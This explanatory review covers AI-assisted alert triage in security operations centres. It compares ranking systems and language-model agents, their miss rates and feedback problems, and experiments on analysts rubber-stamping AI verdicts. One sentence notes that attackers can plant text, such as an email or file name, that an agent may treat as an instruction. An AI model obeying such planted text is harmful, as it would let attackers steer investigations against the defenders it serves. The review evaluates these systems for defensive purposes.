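Microsoft ranks incidents, which are groups of related alerts, in a feature of its Defender product called Queue Assistant. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, explain the method. The system breaks each incident down into components, such as the detector that raised the alert, the attack technique and any critical machine involved, and gives rarer components more weight:

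rarity weight = log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of incidents in the past 30 days, and n is the number that contain the component. Out of a million incidents, a component found in 1,000 has a weight of about 6.9, and one found in half of them has a weight of about 0.7. Each time a component is repeated, it adds less. Security researchers at Microsoft also adjust some weights by hand, mainly to reduce the influence of rare but unimportant components.

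To test the ranking, security experts reviewed the live queues of 1,000 customers and picked the incidents that deserved attention first, without seeing the system's scores. On average, 92.8 per cent of the system's top ten incidents matched the experts' priorities, compared with 52.1 per cent when the queue was sorted by severity. The paper calls this figure precision, but it measures agreement about urgency, not the share of incidents that were real attacks.

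Microsoft also examined what analysts clicked on after the launch. Analysts looked at alert details for 5.8 per cent more of the incidents in the system's top ten than in the top ten by severity, and they opened those details 17.5 per cent more often in total. Part of this difference may reflect position on the screen, because analysts were using the system's order and the severity ranking was calculated only for comparison. Freitas and colleagues therefore say that the figures do not show a causal effect on productivity or on the value of the incidents.

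Even without that problem, more clicks would not show that analysts made better decisions. An analyst may open a harmless incident because it is at the top, or open a real attack and wrongly close it. Repeated views might mean that the evidence was important or confusing. To show that decisions improved, Microsoft would have to compare them with what the incidents turned out to be. In the click data, users kept the default ranking in 97.4 per cent of sessions, which suggests that the order matters and that an attack near the bottom may get little attention.

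### CORTEX and other language-model agents

CORTEX divides an investigation among several agents. For the Lisbon login, one agent classifies the alert as suspected impossible travel and chooses the matching procedure. Another retrieves the account's recent logins, with their locations and internet providers. A third compares the distance between logins with the time between them, checks for innocent explanations such as a VPN, and writes the verdict. The system escalates the alert if any procedure gives grounds to do so.

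Some of the procedures could miss an attack even if the agents followed them perfectly. One treats a high-risk login to Office 365 as harmless if the account has no other recent high-risk activity, which may well be true of an intruder's first login. Another escalates malicious PowerShell commands, a common way to control Windows machines, only if the user is an administrator, so it would not escalate those run by malware under an ordinary user's account.

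The researchers tested CORTEX offline on pseudonymised investigations from working centres. Four of the seven authors are from Fluency Security, a vendor. CORTEX had a false-positive rate of 14.2 per cent, against 24.9 per cent for a single agent with the same tools, but its median time per alert was 152 seconds, against 45 for the single agent. The definition of the false-positive rate is unclear, because *CORTEX* says it was computed on "non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth", which would normally describe missed attacks.

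The paper gives no workload reduction or false-negative rate. It does give an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.78 for alerts that required action. This sets a limit on the misses:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With an F1 of 0.78, CORTEX could have missed as many as 36 per cent of the alerts that required action. This upper limit assumes a precision of 100 per cent, which would put recall at 64 per cent. If precision was lower, CORTEX missed fewer of these alerts, possibly far fewer.

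Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) measured missed attacks in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of AIT's recorded activity through a working SIEM and gave agents 1,247 alerts to investigate, 225 of them from attacks. The agents all used the same language model but organised their work in one of five ways. The best design missed 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2 per cent.

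The agents' main weakness was dismissing alerts when their searches found nothing. When searches for related activity returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88 per cent of attack alerts. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched for the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Four designs also retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although nobody may ever look at a dismissed alert again.

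Asking an agent to check its own work made the results worse. One design that reviewed its own decisions corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones. Another, which wrote and answered its own checking questions, corrected 25 but made 132 correct ones wrong. During these reviews, the agents often reinterpreted evidence they already had instead of looking for more.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. On the same alerts, it missed 3.1 per cent of attacks and escalated 18.4 per cent of all alerts.

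That is a large improvement, but the test was narrow. The researchers designed the new system after studying failures on these same alerts, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from just two detection rules for failed web requests. Neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules and closed everything else would have missed only 2.2 per cent of attack alerts, with no false positives. Nobody could have chosen that filter without knowing which alerts were attacks, but its accuracy on this sample means that the test provides little evidence about quieter attacks. Only two of the alerts involved an attacker gaining higher privileges on a machine.

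Attackers can also write text, such as an email or a file name, that a language model may treat as an instruction during its investigation.

### Comparing the error rates

The reported false-negative rates range from about 1 to 70 per cent, but the tests differ too much for a ranking of the systems.

| System | Test data | Workload reduction | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AACT | Live, 3.1 million alerts at Sophos | 61% | 1.36%, estimated from a sample |
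| AACT | Synthetic, AIT test networks | 95% | 9.0% |
| Risk-based alerting | Simulated attacks, two of eight datasets | 90%, if analysts read only the top tenth | About 2% |
| CORTEX | Real cases, tested offline | Not reported | Not reported |
| Five agent designs (Tsegai and colleagues) | Synthetic, replayed from AIT | 86–92% | 40.4–70.2% |
| Redesigned agents (Tsegai and colleagues) | Synthetic, replayed from AIT | 82% | 3.1% |

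In AACT's live test, a miss is an alert that an analyst would have investigated. In the synthetic tests, where the researchers knew which alerts came from the simulated attacks, a miss is one of those alerts. The miss rates are calculated per alert, not per attack, so missing one alert from a noisy scan weighs as much as missing the only alert about a stolen password.

Much of the evidence comes from the AIT recordings, which supplied the data for *CT0*, for AACT's synthetic test, for the agent tests by Tsegai and colleagues and for two of the eight datasets in the test of risk-based alerting. A quirk of those test networks could affect all four studies. For one of them, Uetz and colleagues found that severity alone ranked the alerts from one detection tool almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99.

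Other published figures are even weaker evidence. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect precision and recall for a language-model agent, but the test used only six invented alerts. Fixed rules reached 75 per cent recall on the same alerts, so the agent caught just one more. Rapid7 (2025), which sells AI triage, advertises a "99.93% benign alert closure rate". On its own, this rate does not measure missed attacks, because a system could close 100 per cent of benign alerts by closing every alert.

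### Missing local context: the nightly backup

Suppose a company backs up its customer database to an outside storage provider at 2 a.m. every night. A detection rule for data theft raises an alert because the backup is a large transfer to an outside address. The alert is a benign trigger, but someone who doesn't know about the backup can't tell the transfer from a theft.

Each design handles the backup differently. AACT will learn to close the alert once analysts have closed it often enough, which requires someone to find out about the backup first. Risk-based alerting can lower the score because the alert comes at the same time every night, but regular timing was one of the weakest signals in the test. CORTEX can look up the machine and the account, but its agents will not find the backup schedule if it exists only in the IT department's spreadsheet. The paper lists incomplete context among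 the system's limitations.

An agent without the schedule may escalate the backup every night and waste an analyst's time. Or it may close the alert because it found nothing suspicious, as the agents in Tsegai's test often did when a search returned no results. Closing the alert would be correct, but only by luck, because the agent could close an alert about a real theft for the same reason.

A triage system with the backup schedule could still miss a theft. An attacker who has taken over the database server could send a copy of the data to a different address at 2.10 a.m., and a system that relied on the machine, the hour and the type of alert might close the alert because all three looked familiar. To tell this transfer from the real backup, the system would need the approved destination, the account that runs the backup and the usual amount of data. Somebody would have to update those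 details whenever the company changed provider.

### Two feedback problems

A triage system that learns from analysts' decisions will also learn their mistakes, including those they make when tired. At Sophos, an alert that analysts do not add to an investigation is immediately labelled benign, whether they dismissed it carefully or carelessly.

Suppose a category produces 200 alerts in a month and ten of them deserve investigation. Attentive analysts would investigate all ten, a rate of 5 per cent, but tired analysts might investigate only two, a rate of 1 per cent. With the lower rate, AACT would tend to score the next alert in the category lower and might close it before any analyst saw it.

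The usual accuracy test can miss this problem because it also relies on analysts' decisions. If the system closes an alert about a real attack, and a tired analyst would have dismissed it too, the test counts the closure as correct. AACT's rate of 1.36 per cent therefore measures how often analysts disagreed with its closures, and the share of real attacks it missed could be higher or lower.

When a system closes alerts automatically, no analyst judges them, so there are no analyst labels to reveal new mistakes. In the Sophos dataset, AACT had already closed 728,834 of about 1.2 million alerts. If the model trained on those closures, it would treat its own predictions as correct answers. An error could then persist for months, even after attackers began to use a technique that had previously been harmless.

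Turcotte and colleagues do not train the system on alerts it closed itself, and they send analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed. The sample includes alerts from every category so that the noisiest categories do not dominate it. The analysts' verdicts provide new labels and an estimate of the system's error rate, although tired analysts may misjudge these alerts too.

A small sample can miss rare errors. If one in 1,000 closed alerts is an attack, a random sample of 500 will contain no attacks about 61 per cent of the time. A centre that finds no errors in such a sample cannot conclude that its system is closing only harmless alerts.

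## Experiments on whether analysts rubber-stamp AI verdicts

Analysts who review AI verdicts can catch the system's mistakes, but most of the verdicts they check will be correct. The more reliable the system is, the more verdicts they must check to find one error, and the easier it is to justify skipping the checks. Researchers can measure how often people approve wrong verdicts by including some in an experiment.

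### The cost and value of a check

A check is worth making when its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

q × d × L > c

Here q is the chance that the verdict is wrong, d is the chance that a check finds the error, L is the loss from a missed attack, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a check takes half an hour of an analyst's time at $80 an hour, so c is $40. If a check finds 80 per cent of errors and a missed attack costs $50,000, checking breaks even at:

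q = c / (d × L) = 40 / (0.8 × 50,000) = 0.001

Checking therefore pays if more than one verdict in 1,000 is wrong. If only one in 5,000 is wrong, each check costs $40 and saves $8 on average, so it is reasonable to defer to the AI.

The loss is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. By the rough calculation given earlier, AACT, the system at Sophos, was wrong about 3 in every 1,000 alerts it closed. If each wrong closure cost $50,000, a check would be worth $120. But nearly all the events behind AACT's known misses had also set off other alerts, so the average loss was probably much smaller. At $10,000, a check would be worth $24, less than it would cost.

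Deferring to the AI can also be reasonable when a check is unlikely to work. An analyst without a list of the company's VPN addresses cannot tell whether the AI was right to call the Lisbon login benign, so d is close to zero and checking wastes time. Approving the verdict is still rubber-stamping, but the analyst has no better option at that moment.

A check can also do harm, because the analyst may overturn a verdict that was correct. Including this risk gives:

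q × d × L > c + (1 − q) × f × H

The new terms are f, the chance that a check overturns a correct verdict, and H, the harm from that mistake, such as an unnecessary investigation. When q is small, nearly all verdicts are correct, so even with a modest f, the harm from overturning correct verdicts can outweigh the benefit of finding errors.

Analysts may have less reason than their employers to check a verdict, because the employer bears the loss from a breach while the analyst does the checking and may fall behind on closed tickets. Suppose investigators trace only one missed attack in ten to the person who approved the verdict, and the analyst worries only about those. For the analyst, L then falls to $5,000 and the break-even point rises to one wrong verdict in 100. If one verdict in 500 is wrong, a check is worth $80 to the employer but only $8 to the analyst, who has a reason to skip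 it. Fear of blame can instead lead analysts, especially at outside providers, to escalate alerts that their employer would rather close.

### Early research on complacency

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) credit Mosier and Skitka with introducing the concept and describe two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. Closing the Lisbon alert because the AI called it benign is close to this. In a commission error, a person follows wrong output without examining it, such as by locking the clerk's account because of a wrong malicious verdict.

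The classic finding on complacency is that steady reliability makes people worse at catching failures. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. One explanation, based on the checking inequality, is that people learn that q is low and stop making the effort to check. They may also lose concentration, and counting errors does not distinguish the two.

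Most early studies found automation bias when operators had several tasks at once. Later research found it in single tasks too, possibly because the automated output was hard to verify. In a meta-analysis of medical studies, Lyell and Coiera found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26 per cent. Analysts in a busy centre often handle several tasks at once, and their evidence takes time to gather, so this research gives good reason to expect complacency in triage, though it does not show how large the effect will be.

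### Microsoft's randomised trial

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested AI verdicts on 167 professional security analysts. Microsoft employs Bono and sells the agent, which judges emails that employees have reported as suspicious. The analysts came from outside Microsoft, and 44 of them had less than a year's experience.

The 93 emails were real ones that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 82 harmless and 11 malicious. The agent agreed every time, so Bono had to create wrong verdicts. He relabelled malicious emails as harmless and gave each one the agent's reasons for a similar harmless email. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 received the reasons for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. He also relabelled some harmless emails as malicious. None of the false reasons obviously contradicted the email.

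Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent's verdict was malicious for five of them, including one planted error, and benign for 20, again including one planted error. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and no mention of AI.
- The aware group (56 people) saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the five malicious verdicts at the front of the queue.
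- The blind group (59 people) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without verdicts or any mention of AI.

Bono told the aware group that about 80 per cent of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95 per cent of its benign verdicts were correct. These rates matched the planted errors exactly. For each email, the analysts could examine screenshots, the text, a list of links and cleaned attachments. They could not change an answer once they had given it.

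| Email | Judgement counted | Aware group | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correct verdict | Malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, correct verdict | Benign | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, wrong "malicious" verdict | Malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Attack, wrong "benign" verdict | Benign | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

Correct verdicts helped analysts, especially with harmless emails. But when the agent wrongly called an attack benign, 46 per cent of the analysts who saw that verdict missed the attack (26 of 56), compared with 17 per cent of the control group (9 of 52).

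In Bono's headline result, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. This figure assumes that the agent makes no errors and that nobody reviews its benign verdicts. With 80 per cent precision and recall, and 20 per cent of emails malicious, the figure falls to about 3.1 times. In both cases, Bono attributes about 83 per cent of the gain to skipping the emails that the agent labels benign, so the gain is weak evidence of how carefully people review a verdict.

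### Whether the analysts rubber-stamped

Bono concludes that analysts "do not simply 'rubber stamp' agent verdicts" but direct their attention to high-risk emails. Part of the evidence is that the aware group spent 53 per cent more time than the control group on malicious emails. The table of times gives its units as seconds, but the figures are almost certainly minutes. It lists 2.8 for each of the five malicious emails, 1.8 for each of the 20 harmless ones and 50.5 for the whole set, which is roughly their sum.

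Bono also points out that the aware group was not significantly more likely than the control group to accept a wrong malicious verdict (54 against 48 per cent). But each analyst saw only one such verdict, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points fewer errors by the aware group to 24 points more, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. Bono planted only five errors of this kind, and those five emails may have looked unusually suspicious. The control group called 48 per cent of them malicious without any prompting, compared with 35 per cent of the other harmless emails.

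The claim that analysts did not rubber-stamp is only partly right for benign verdicts. As a group, they did not simply accept these verdicts, since they spent nearly two minutes on the average harmless email, overruled 14 per cent of correct benign verdicts and caught 54 per cent of the planted attacks. But these figures combine all the analysts, some of whom may have checked every email while others accepted the verdicts almost at once. Even if everyone looked at the evidence, seeing the verdict made them much less likely to contradict it.

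Signal detection theory can help to show what changed, because it separates an analyst's criterion from their sensitivity, the ability to distinguish attacks from harmless emails. Sensitivity is:

z(share of attacks caught) − z(share of harmless emails called malicious)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, and a sensitivity of zero means guessing. For emails the agent called benign, the group averages give a sensitivity of about 1.2 for the aware group and 1.3 for the control group. The small difference suggests that the aware group could distinguish attacks almost as well as the control group but required more evidence before calling an email malicious. These estimates are rough because they rest on one planted attack per person.

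Under the trial's scoring, requiring more evidence was sensible. Analysts earned four points for identifying an attack and one for identifying a harmless email. Someone who accepted all 20 benign verdicts would have scored 19 points. Someone who judged those emails as accurately as the control group would have scored about 15.7, because false alarms would have lost more points than catching the attack more often would have gained. Someone as accurate as the aware group would have scored about 18.5. Accepting every verdict would also have been quicker, and analysts who worked in good faith were paid $35 to $85 based on both speed and accuracy.

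Deference to the AI earned participants more points, but a missed attack can matter much more to an employer than it did to them. If one benign verdict in 20 is wrong, the control group's performance becomes preferable once a missed attack is about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm, ignoring the time spent. If a missed attack costs $50,000 and a false alarm costs $40 to investigate, the attack is 1,250 times as harmful, and the same deference would be very expensive for the employer.

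### Limits of the Microsoft trial

The verdicts alone may not explain the 29-point difference in missed attacks. The aware group always saw the attack labelled benign after the five emails labelled malicious, whereas the control group saw its emails in random order. An analyst who had just seen several attacks might have expected the rest to be harmless. The blind group saw emails in the same order as the aware group but without the verdicts, so its miss rate would help to separate the two effects. Bono uses the blind group to divide up the productivity gain but does not report its miss rate for the planted errors.

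Bono also excluded 13 people who scored below 40 per cent, including three in the aware group and four in the control group. The published percentages fit groups of 56 and 52, so the 167 analysts seem to be those left after the exclusions. The exclusions are unlikely to explain the result. Even if all three people excluded from the aware group had caught the planted attack and all four excluded controls had missed it, the miss rates would be 44 per cent in the aware group and 23 per cent in the control group.

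The planted errors differ from the mistakes an AI system makes on its own. The agent had originally identified these attacks correctly, so they were probably easier than the ones it misses in practice. Analysts might miss more of those harder attacks even without AI. But the AI's own mistakes may come with weak or contradictory reasons that would alert a careful reader, whereas Bono chose reasons that fitted the email.

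The session lasted about 50 minutes, so it could not show whether analysts become complacent after months of correct verdicts. The participants knew from the start that one in 20 benign verdicts was wrong. In a centre where one in 1,000 is wrong, analysts would have less reason to check and fewer chances to learn what an error looks like. The participants also judged another company's email for a one-off payment, so they lacked an employee's knowledge of the organisation and had no stake in protecting it.

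Microsoft has no obvious commercial reason to hide the high miss rate, because its product already closes emails it classifies as benign. Bono argues that analysts add little by reviewing these emails because they mostly agree with the agent, although they still caught 54 per cent of the planted attacks.

### Other experiments with security tasks

A study that tested Dropzone AI's product with 148 participants found a larger improvement in accuracy. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports the results, while Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn’t* attributes the study to Dropzone itself. Participants investigated two alerts, with or without the AI. One concerned public access to files in Amazon's cloud storage, and the other a failed login to Microsoft Entra, a service that manages user accounts.

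| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion, cloud storage | 97% | 68% |
| Correct conclusion, failed login | 85% | 63% |
| Fall in completeness from first alert to second | 16% | 29% |
| Change in length of investigation steps | +7% | −27% |

The AI group was also 45 per cent faster on one alert and 61 per cent faster on the other. The Cloud Security Alliance's account does not mention any wrong AI advice. If the AI was right about both alerts, participants could have reached the correct conclusions by copying it. The accuracy figures therefore cannot show whether participants checked the AI or would have noticed a mistake.

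The study is also weak evidence about fatigue. Participants in both groups did less complete work on the second alert, but that alert may have been harder, and two alerts are far fewer than an analyst handles in a shift. The Cloud Security Alliance treats longer notes as a sign of rigour, but people can lengthen their notes by copying the AI's text. Completeness did fall less in the group using AI, which suggests that the AI reminded participants of steps they would otherwise have left out.

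In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) recorded when the AI gave wrong advice, but did not plant any errors. They asked 34 people to classify emails and 24 to classify network traffic, first alone and then with a language model. Some of the email group worked in the reverse order. The traffic group had all studied computer science, but none were professional analysts. The assistants were Llama 2 for emails and GPT-4 for traffic, both several generations old by 2026. In pilot studies, overly agreeable models had biased participants, so the researchers instructed both assistants to reach their own conclusions.

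The email assistant was wrong in 9 per cent of its responses and the traffic assistant in 13 per cent. Tariq and colleagues found more helpful changes than harmful ones. Participants switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one in 14 cases in each task, and from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in three email cases and five traffic cases. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice eight times with emails and six times with traffic. These counts cannot be compared with Bono's 46 per cent, because the assistants' errors occurred naturally and most responses gave participants no wrong advice to follow.

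People working with the assistants also had higher F1 scores than either people or assistants alone. For emails, F1 was 0.75 for the model, 0.81 for people and 0.84 for the two together. For traffic, the figures were 0.67, 0.65 and 0.77. Participants using the email assistant reached 77 per cent precision, compared with 60 per cent for the assistant alone, so they must have rejected some of its false alarms. The traffic results are harder to interpret because participants always worked alone first, so practice may account for part of the gain.

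In the email task, people were more likely to follow advice that the assistant stated definitively, with nearly five times the odds in Tariq's statistical model. An AI triage system that calls every login "benign" with the same assurance could therefore make its rare mistakes harder to catch. But the study used only three AI-assisted emails per person, so how much wording matters is very uncertain.

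### Experts, time pressure and earlier judgements

Automation bias may be weaker when experts do their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of people who used AI to analyse data. It reports evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. Most of the nine tested paid online workers, or experts on tasks unrelated to their jobs. Three studies of experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four that found no bias also tested experts on their own tasks.

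Motivation could explain this pattern, since online workers earn more by finishing quickly, but so could other differences between the studies, such as task difficulty. Ziadeh and Knoche did not calculate a pooled effect, and their breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten. Their comparison gives some reason to hope that analysts protecting their own organisation would check more carefully than Bono's participants, who were professionals working on unfamiliar email, though it does not show that expertise is enough.

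Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and two weeks later repeated the task with estimates from an AI system to help. They judged half of the images with a ten-second countdown. A case counted as automation bias if an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold, which matters for DNA testing, and the expert then followed the AI to the wrong side.

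The AI led an expert from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The rate was the same with and without time pressure (19 of 280 each). In another 29 cases, the AI did the reverse. Even so, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with AI.

Time pressure did make the harmful changes larger. When experts followed the AI to the wrong side, their estimates were off by an average of 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. Across the whole study, they also gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. A backlog could similarly make analysts rely more on AI verdicts, although a ten-second countdown is not much like a long queue.

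The 7 per cent rate is not comparable with the 46 per cent in Microsoft's trial, because Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assessments, including those with good AI advice, whereas Bono counted only attacks with a wrong verdict. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in a quarter of the 560 assessments, the same 38 errors would be 27 per cent of the cases with wrong advice. The experts also never repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 errors may come from changes they would have made anyway.

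Kahn and colleagues report figures for both ways of counting. They asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. Participants answered first, then received advice described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test three years earlier.

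On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent when they modelled only the trials with wrong advice. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice because of their military training, as the researchers suggest. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice rounds against 52 per cent for the public, although the model takes this into account.

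Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably overstates how often people distrusted good advice. Taken at face value, it would make distrust a much bigger problem than automation bias. However, the number of trials is close to what one would expect if the researchers counted every easy image with AI advice, including those where the participant's first answer already agreed with the AI and there was no reason to switch.

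The rates in these two experiments may be lower partly because participants made their own judgements first. The cadets gave an answer before they saw any advice, and the pathologists had judged every image two weeks earlier. Bono's aware group saw the verdict alongside the email, before making any judgement of their own. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming a view. The experiments also differed in their tasks and participants, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the order.

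### The effort of correcting an AI suggestion

People may also accept a wrong suggestion because rejecting it creates more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, and everyone could compare each figure with the relevant table. Half had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected an AI figure, while the other half only had to mark it wrong.

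Participants who had to enter a correction were more reluctant to reject suggestions. They accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66. That difference disappeared in a statistical model that included other factors. In triage, escalating an alert often requires a written explanation, while accepting a benign verdict may take one click. The same reluctance would matter there even if overall accuracy did not fall, because missing an attack is usually worse than investigating a harmless event.

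Beck and colleagues found no evidence that early experience or a bonus changed how well people checked suggestions. The first three suggestions were correct for some participants and wrong for others, but both groups performed about equally well on the next seven. This seems to conflict with the classic complacency research, although three correct answers are much weaker evidence of reliability than months of correct verdicts. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants also had no clear effect. It may have been too small, or the task may have been too difficult for extra effort to help.

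Attitudes to AI mattered more. Participants who had expressed a negative view of AI and automation in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than those with a positive view. They also rejected more correct suggestions, but were more accurate overall. Four of the last seven suggestions were wrong, so general suspicion was a good strategy. If a triage system is wrong once in 1,000 verdicts, the same suspicion could lead to many unnecessary investigations and catch few extra attacks.

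The experiment had no group without AI suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the errors the AI caused. Participants were much better at finding some types of error than others. They caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented figures and about 77 per cent of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. An analyst may similarly notice that an AI has copied the wrong network address, yet accept its claim that a blocked connection to an attacker's server is harmless.

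## How analysts check AI output in working centres

The experiments above were too short to show whether checking declines as analysts get used to an AI system. Studies of working centres follow analysts for longer but measure their checking less precisely.

### Questions to a chatbot

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts worked in Ireland and Canada for the security company eSentire, according to SC Magazine UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs*. Ndichu and colleagues report that the analysts wanted help to understand, analyse or write commands in 31 per cent of queries, and help with text in 22 per cent. About 41 per cent of interactions were one-off conversations, and only some analysts became regular users.

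In a study run by eSentire and CSIRO, the Australian science agency, analysts mostly wanted help making sense of evidence and seldom asked the model to make an important security decision. CSIRO says they preferred evidence and context to support their own decisions.

This is only weak evidence against rubber-stamping. Analysts averaged 69 queries each, about seven a month, and the model gave a verdict only when asked, whereas AI triage gives one with every alert. An explanation can also lead an analyst to close an alert without asking for a verdict, for example if the model wrongly describes a malicious command as part of a software update. Chat logs do not show whether the analyst checked the explanation first.

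### An AI companion in a university centre

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how two doctoral students spent 14 months as tier 1 analysts at a large university's security operations centre and built an agent called the Companion while there. When an analyst loads a ticket (the record of an alert), the Companion looks up the outside address in threat databases, finds the internal machine that contacted it and traces the machine's owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict, evidence and a recommendation. The Companion has read-only access to the centre's systems, and the analyst edits the report and closes the ticket.

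*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes how the two students first timed the agent on eight tickets. They handled each ticket twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and alternated which method came first. The paper gives an average time saving of about 40 per cent, but its timings add up to a saving of 36 per cent, and the saving depended heavily on the order.

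| Order | Total time by hand | Total time with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first, four tickets | 63.6 minutes | 27.8 minutes | 56% |
| AI first, four tickets | 41.6 minutes | 39.9 minutes | 4% |
| All eight tickets | 105.1 minutes | 67.7 minutes | 36% |

The students already knew the case on their second attempt, so whichever method came second looked faster. On first attempts alone, a ticket took 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the agent, or 37 per cent less time. This compares four tickets handled manually with four different tickets handled with the agent, and the people who built the tool did the timing.

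Other analysts then used the Companion for the last four months of the fieldwork. The researchers examined the 108 tickets that six of these analysts ran through it up to the end of July 2026. Three of the six handled 100 of the tickets.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the Companion | Analyst's own estimate by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of case |
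| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex |

Banstola and colleagues estimate the saving at 30 to 50 per cent for these three. The estimate depends on the analysts remembering how long manual work took, and they chose which tickets to give the Companion. A5 claimed to save ten minutes per ticket, which is impossible for routine tickets that took eight minutes. But the recorded times include interruptions, so the true saving could be larger for some tickets.

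No analyst is reported to have given up the Companion by choice. One left the centre a week after getting access, another left partway through, and a third got access only in the final two weeks. Whenever the Companion was offline for maintenance, the three main users asked when it would be back. By the end, A2 said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

### What the analysts checked

At first, the analysts handled only three tickets with the Companion in more than four weeks, and one insisted on repeating its searches by hand. They normally attached screenshots from each database to their reports, but the Companion supplied its results as text, which a language model can invent. The researchers then made it take a screenshot of each page it consulted. Use grew quickly, and in the last four weeks analysts ran nearly half of the centre's tickets through it. They kept at least some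 of its screenshots in 90 per cent of the later reports.

A screenshot makes checking much less work because the analyst can confirm a result without repeating the search, but it confirms only what the database displayed. In one case, a computer had contacted a harmless service that reports a visitor's internet address. The alert included a link to a malware sample as background, and the Companion looked up the sample and wrongly reported that it was on the computer. The analyst closed the ticket as benign. A screenshot of that lookup would be authentic but would still support a false conclusion.

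Analysts filed the Companion's text unchanged in 35 of the 108 tickets, used part of it in 63 and rewrote the report in 10. Unchanged text does not prove rubber-stamping, because a careful reader may find nothing to correct. The verdicts are more informative:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Closed as benign | Left uncertain | Judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
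| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

(Some of these counts follow by subtraction from the published totals.)

The analysts changed the verdict in a third of the tickets. Nearly all their changes made the verdict less serious, and they accepted all 38 benign verdicts, whereas analysts in Microsoft's trial overruled 14 per cent of correct benign verdicts. The Companion's benign verdicts may have been the easy cases, because it could call a doubtful one uncertain. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so both the centre and the study would have missed an attack among those 38.

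Local knowledge explains many of the changes. Of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign, 15 involved a connection to a Cloudflare tunnel, which makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set up these tunnels on their own devices. That is a good reason to think any one tunnel is harmless, but analysts could dismiss an intruder's tunnel for the same reason. An analyst who closes these tickets by habit could miss a real intrusion, as could one who has already closed forty VPN alerts.

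One case also provides direct evidence of careful reading. In a report, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered that the address was invented by asking where it had come from. Analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message in only 17 of the 108 tickets, though they could also inspect its searches without asking.

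Banstola and colleagues conclude that their observations seem to ease concern about excessive trust. However, the conditions favoured caution. Managers gave access only to experienced analysts, all with at least six months at the centre, and the analysts used an unofficial tool at their own risk. The researchers say that trust may change if a centre formally approves such a system.

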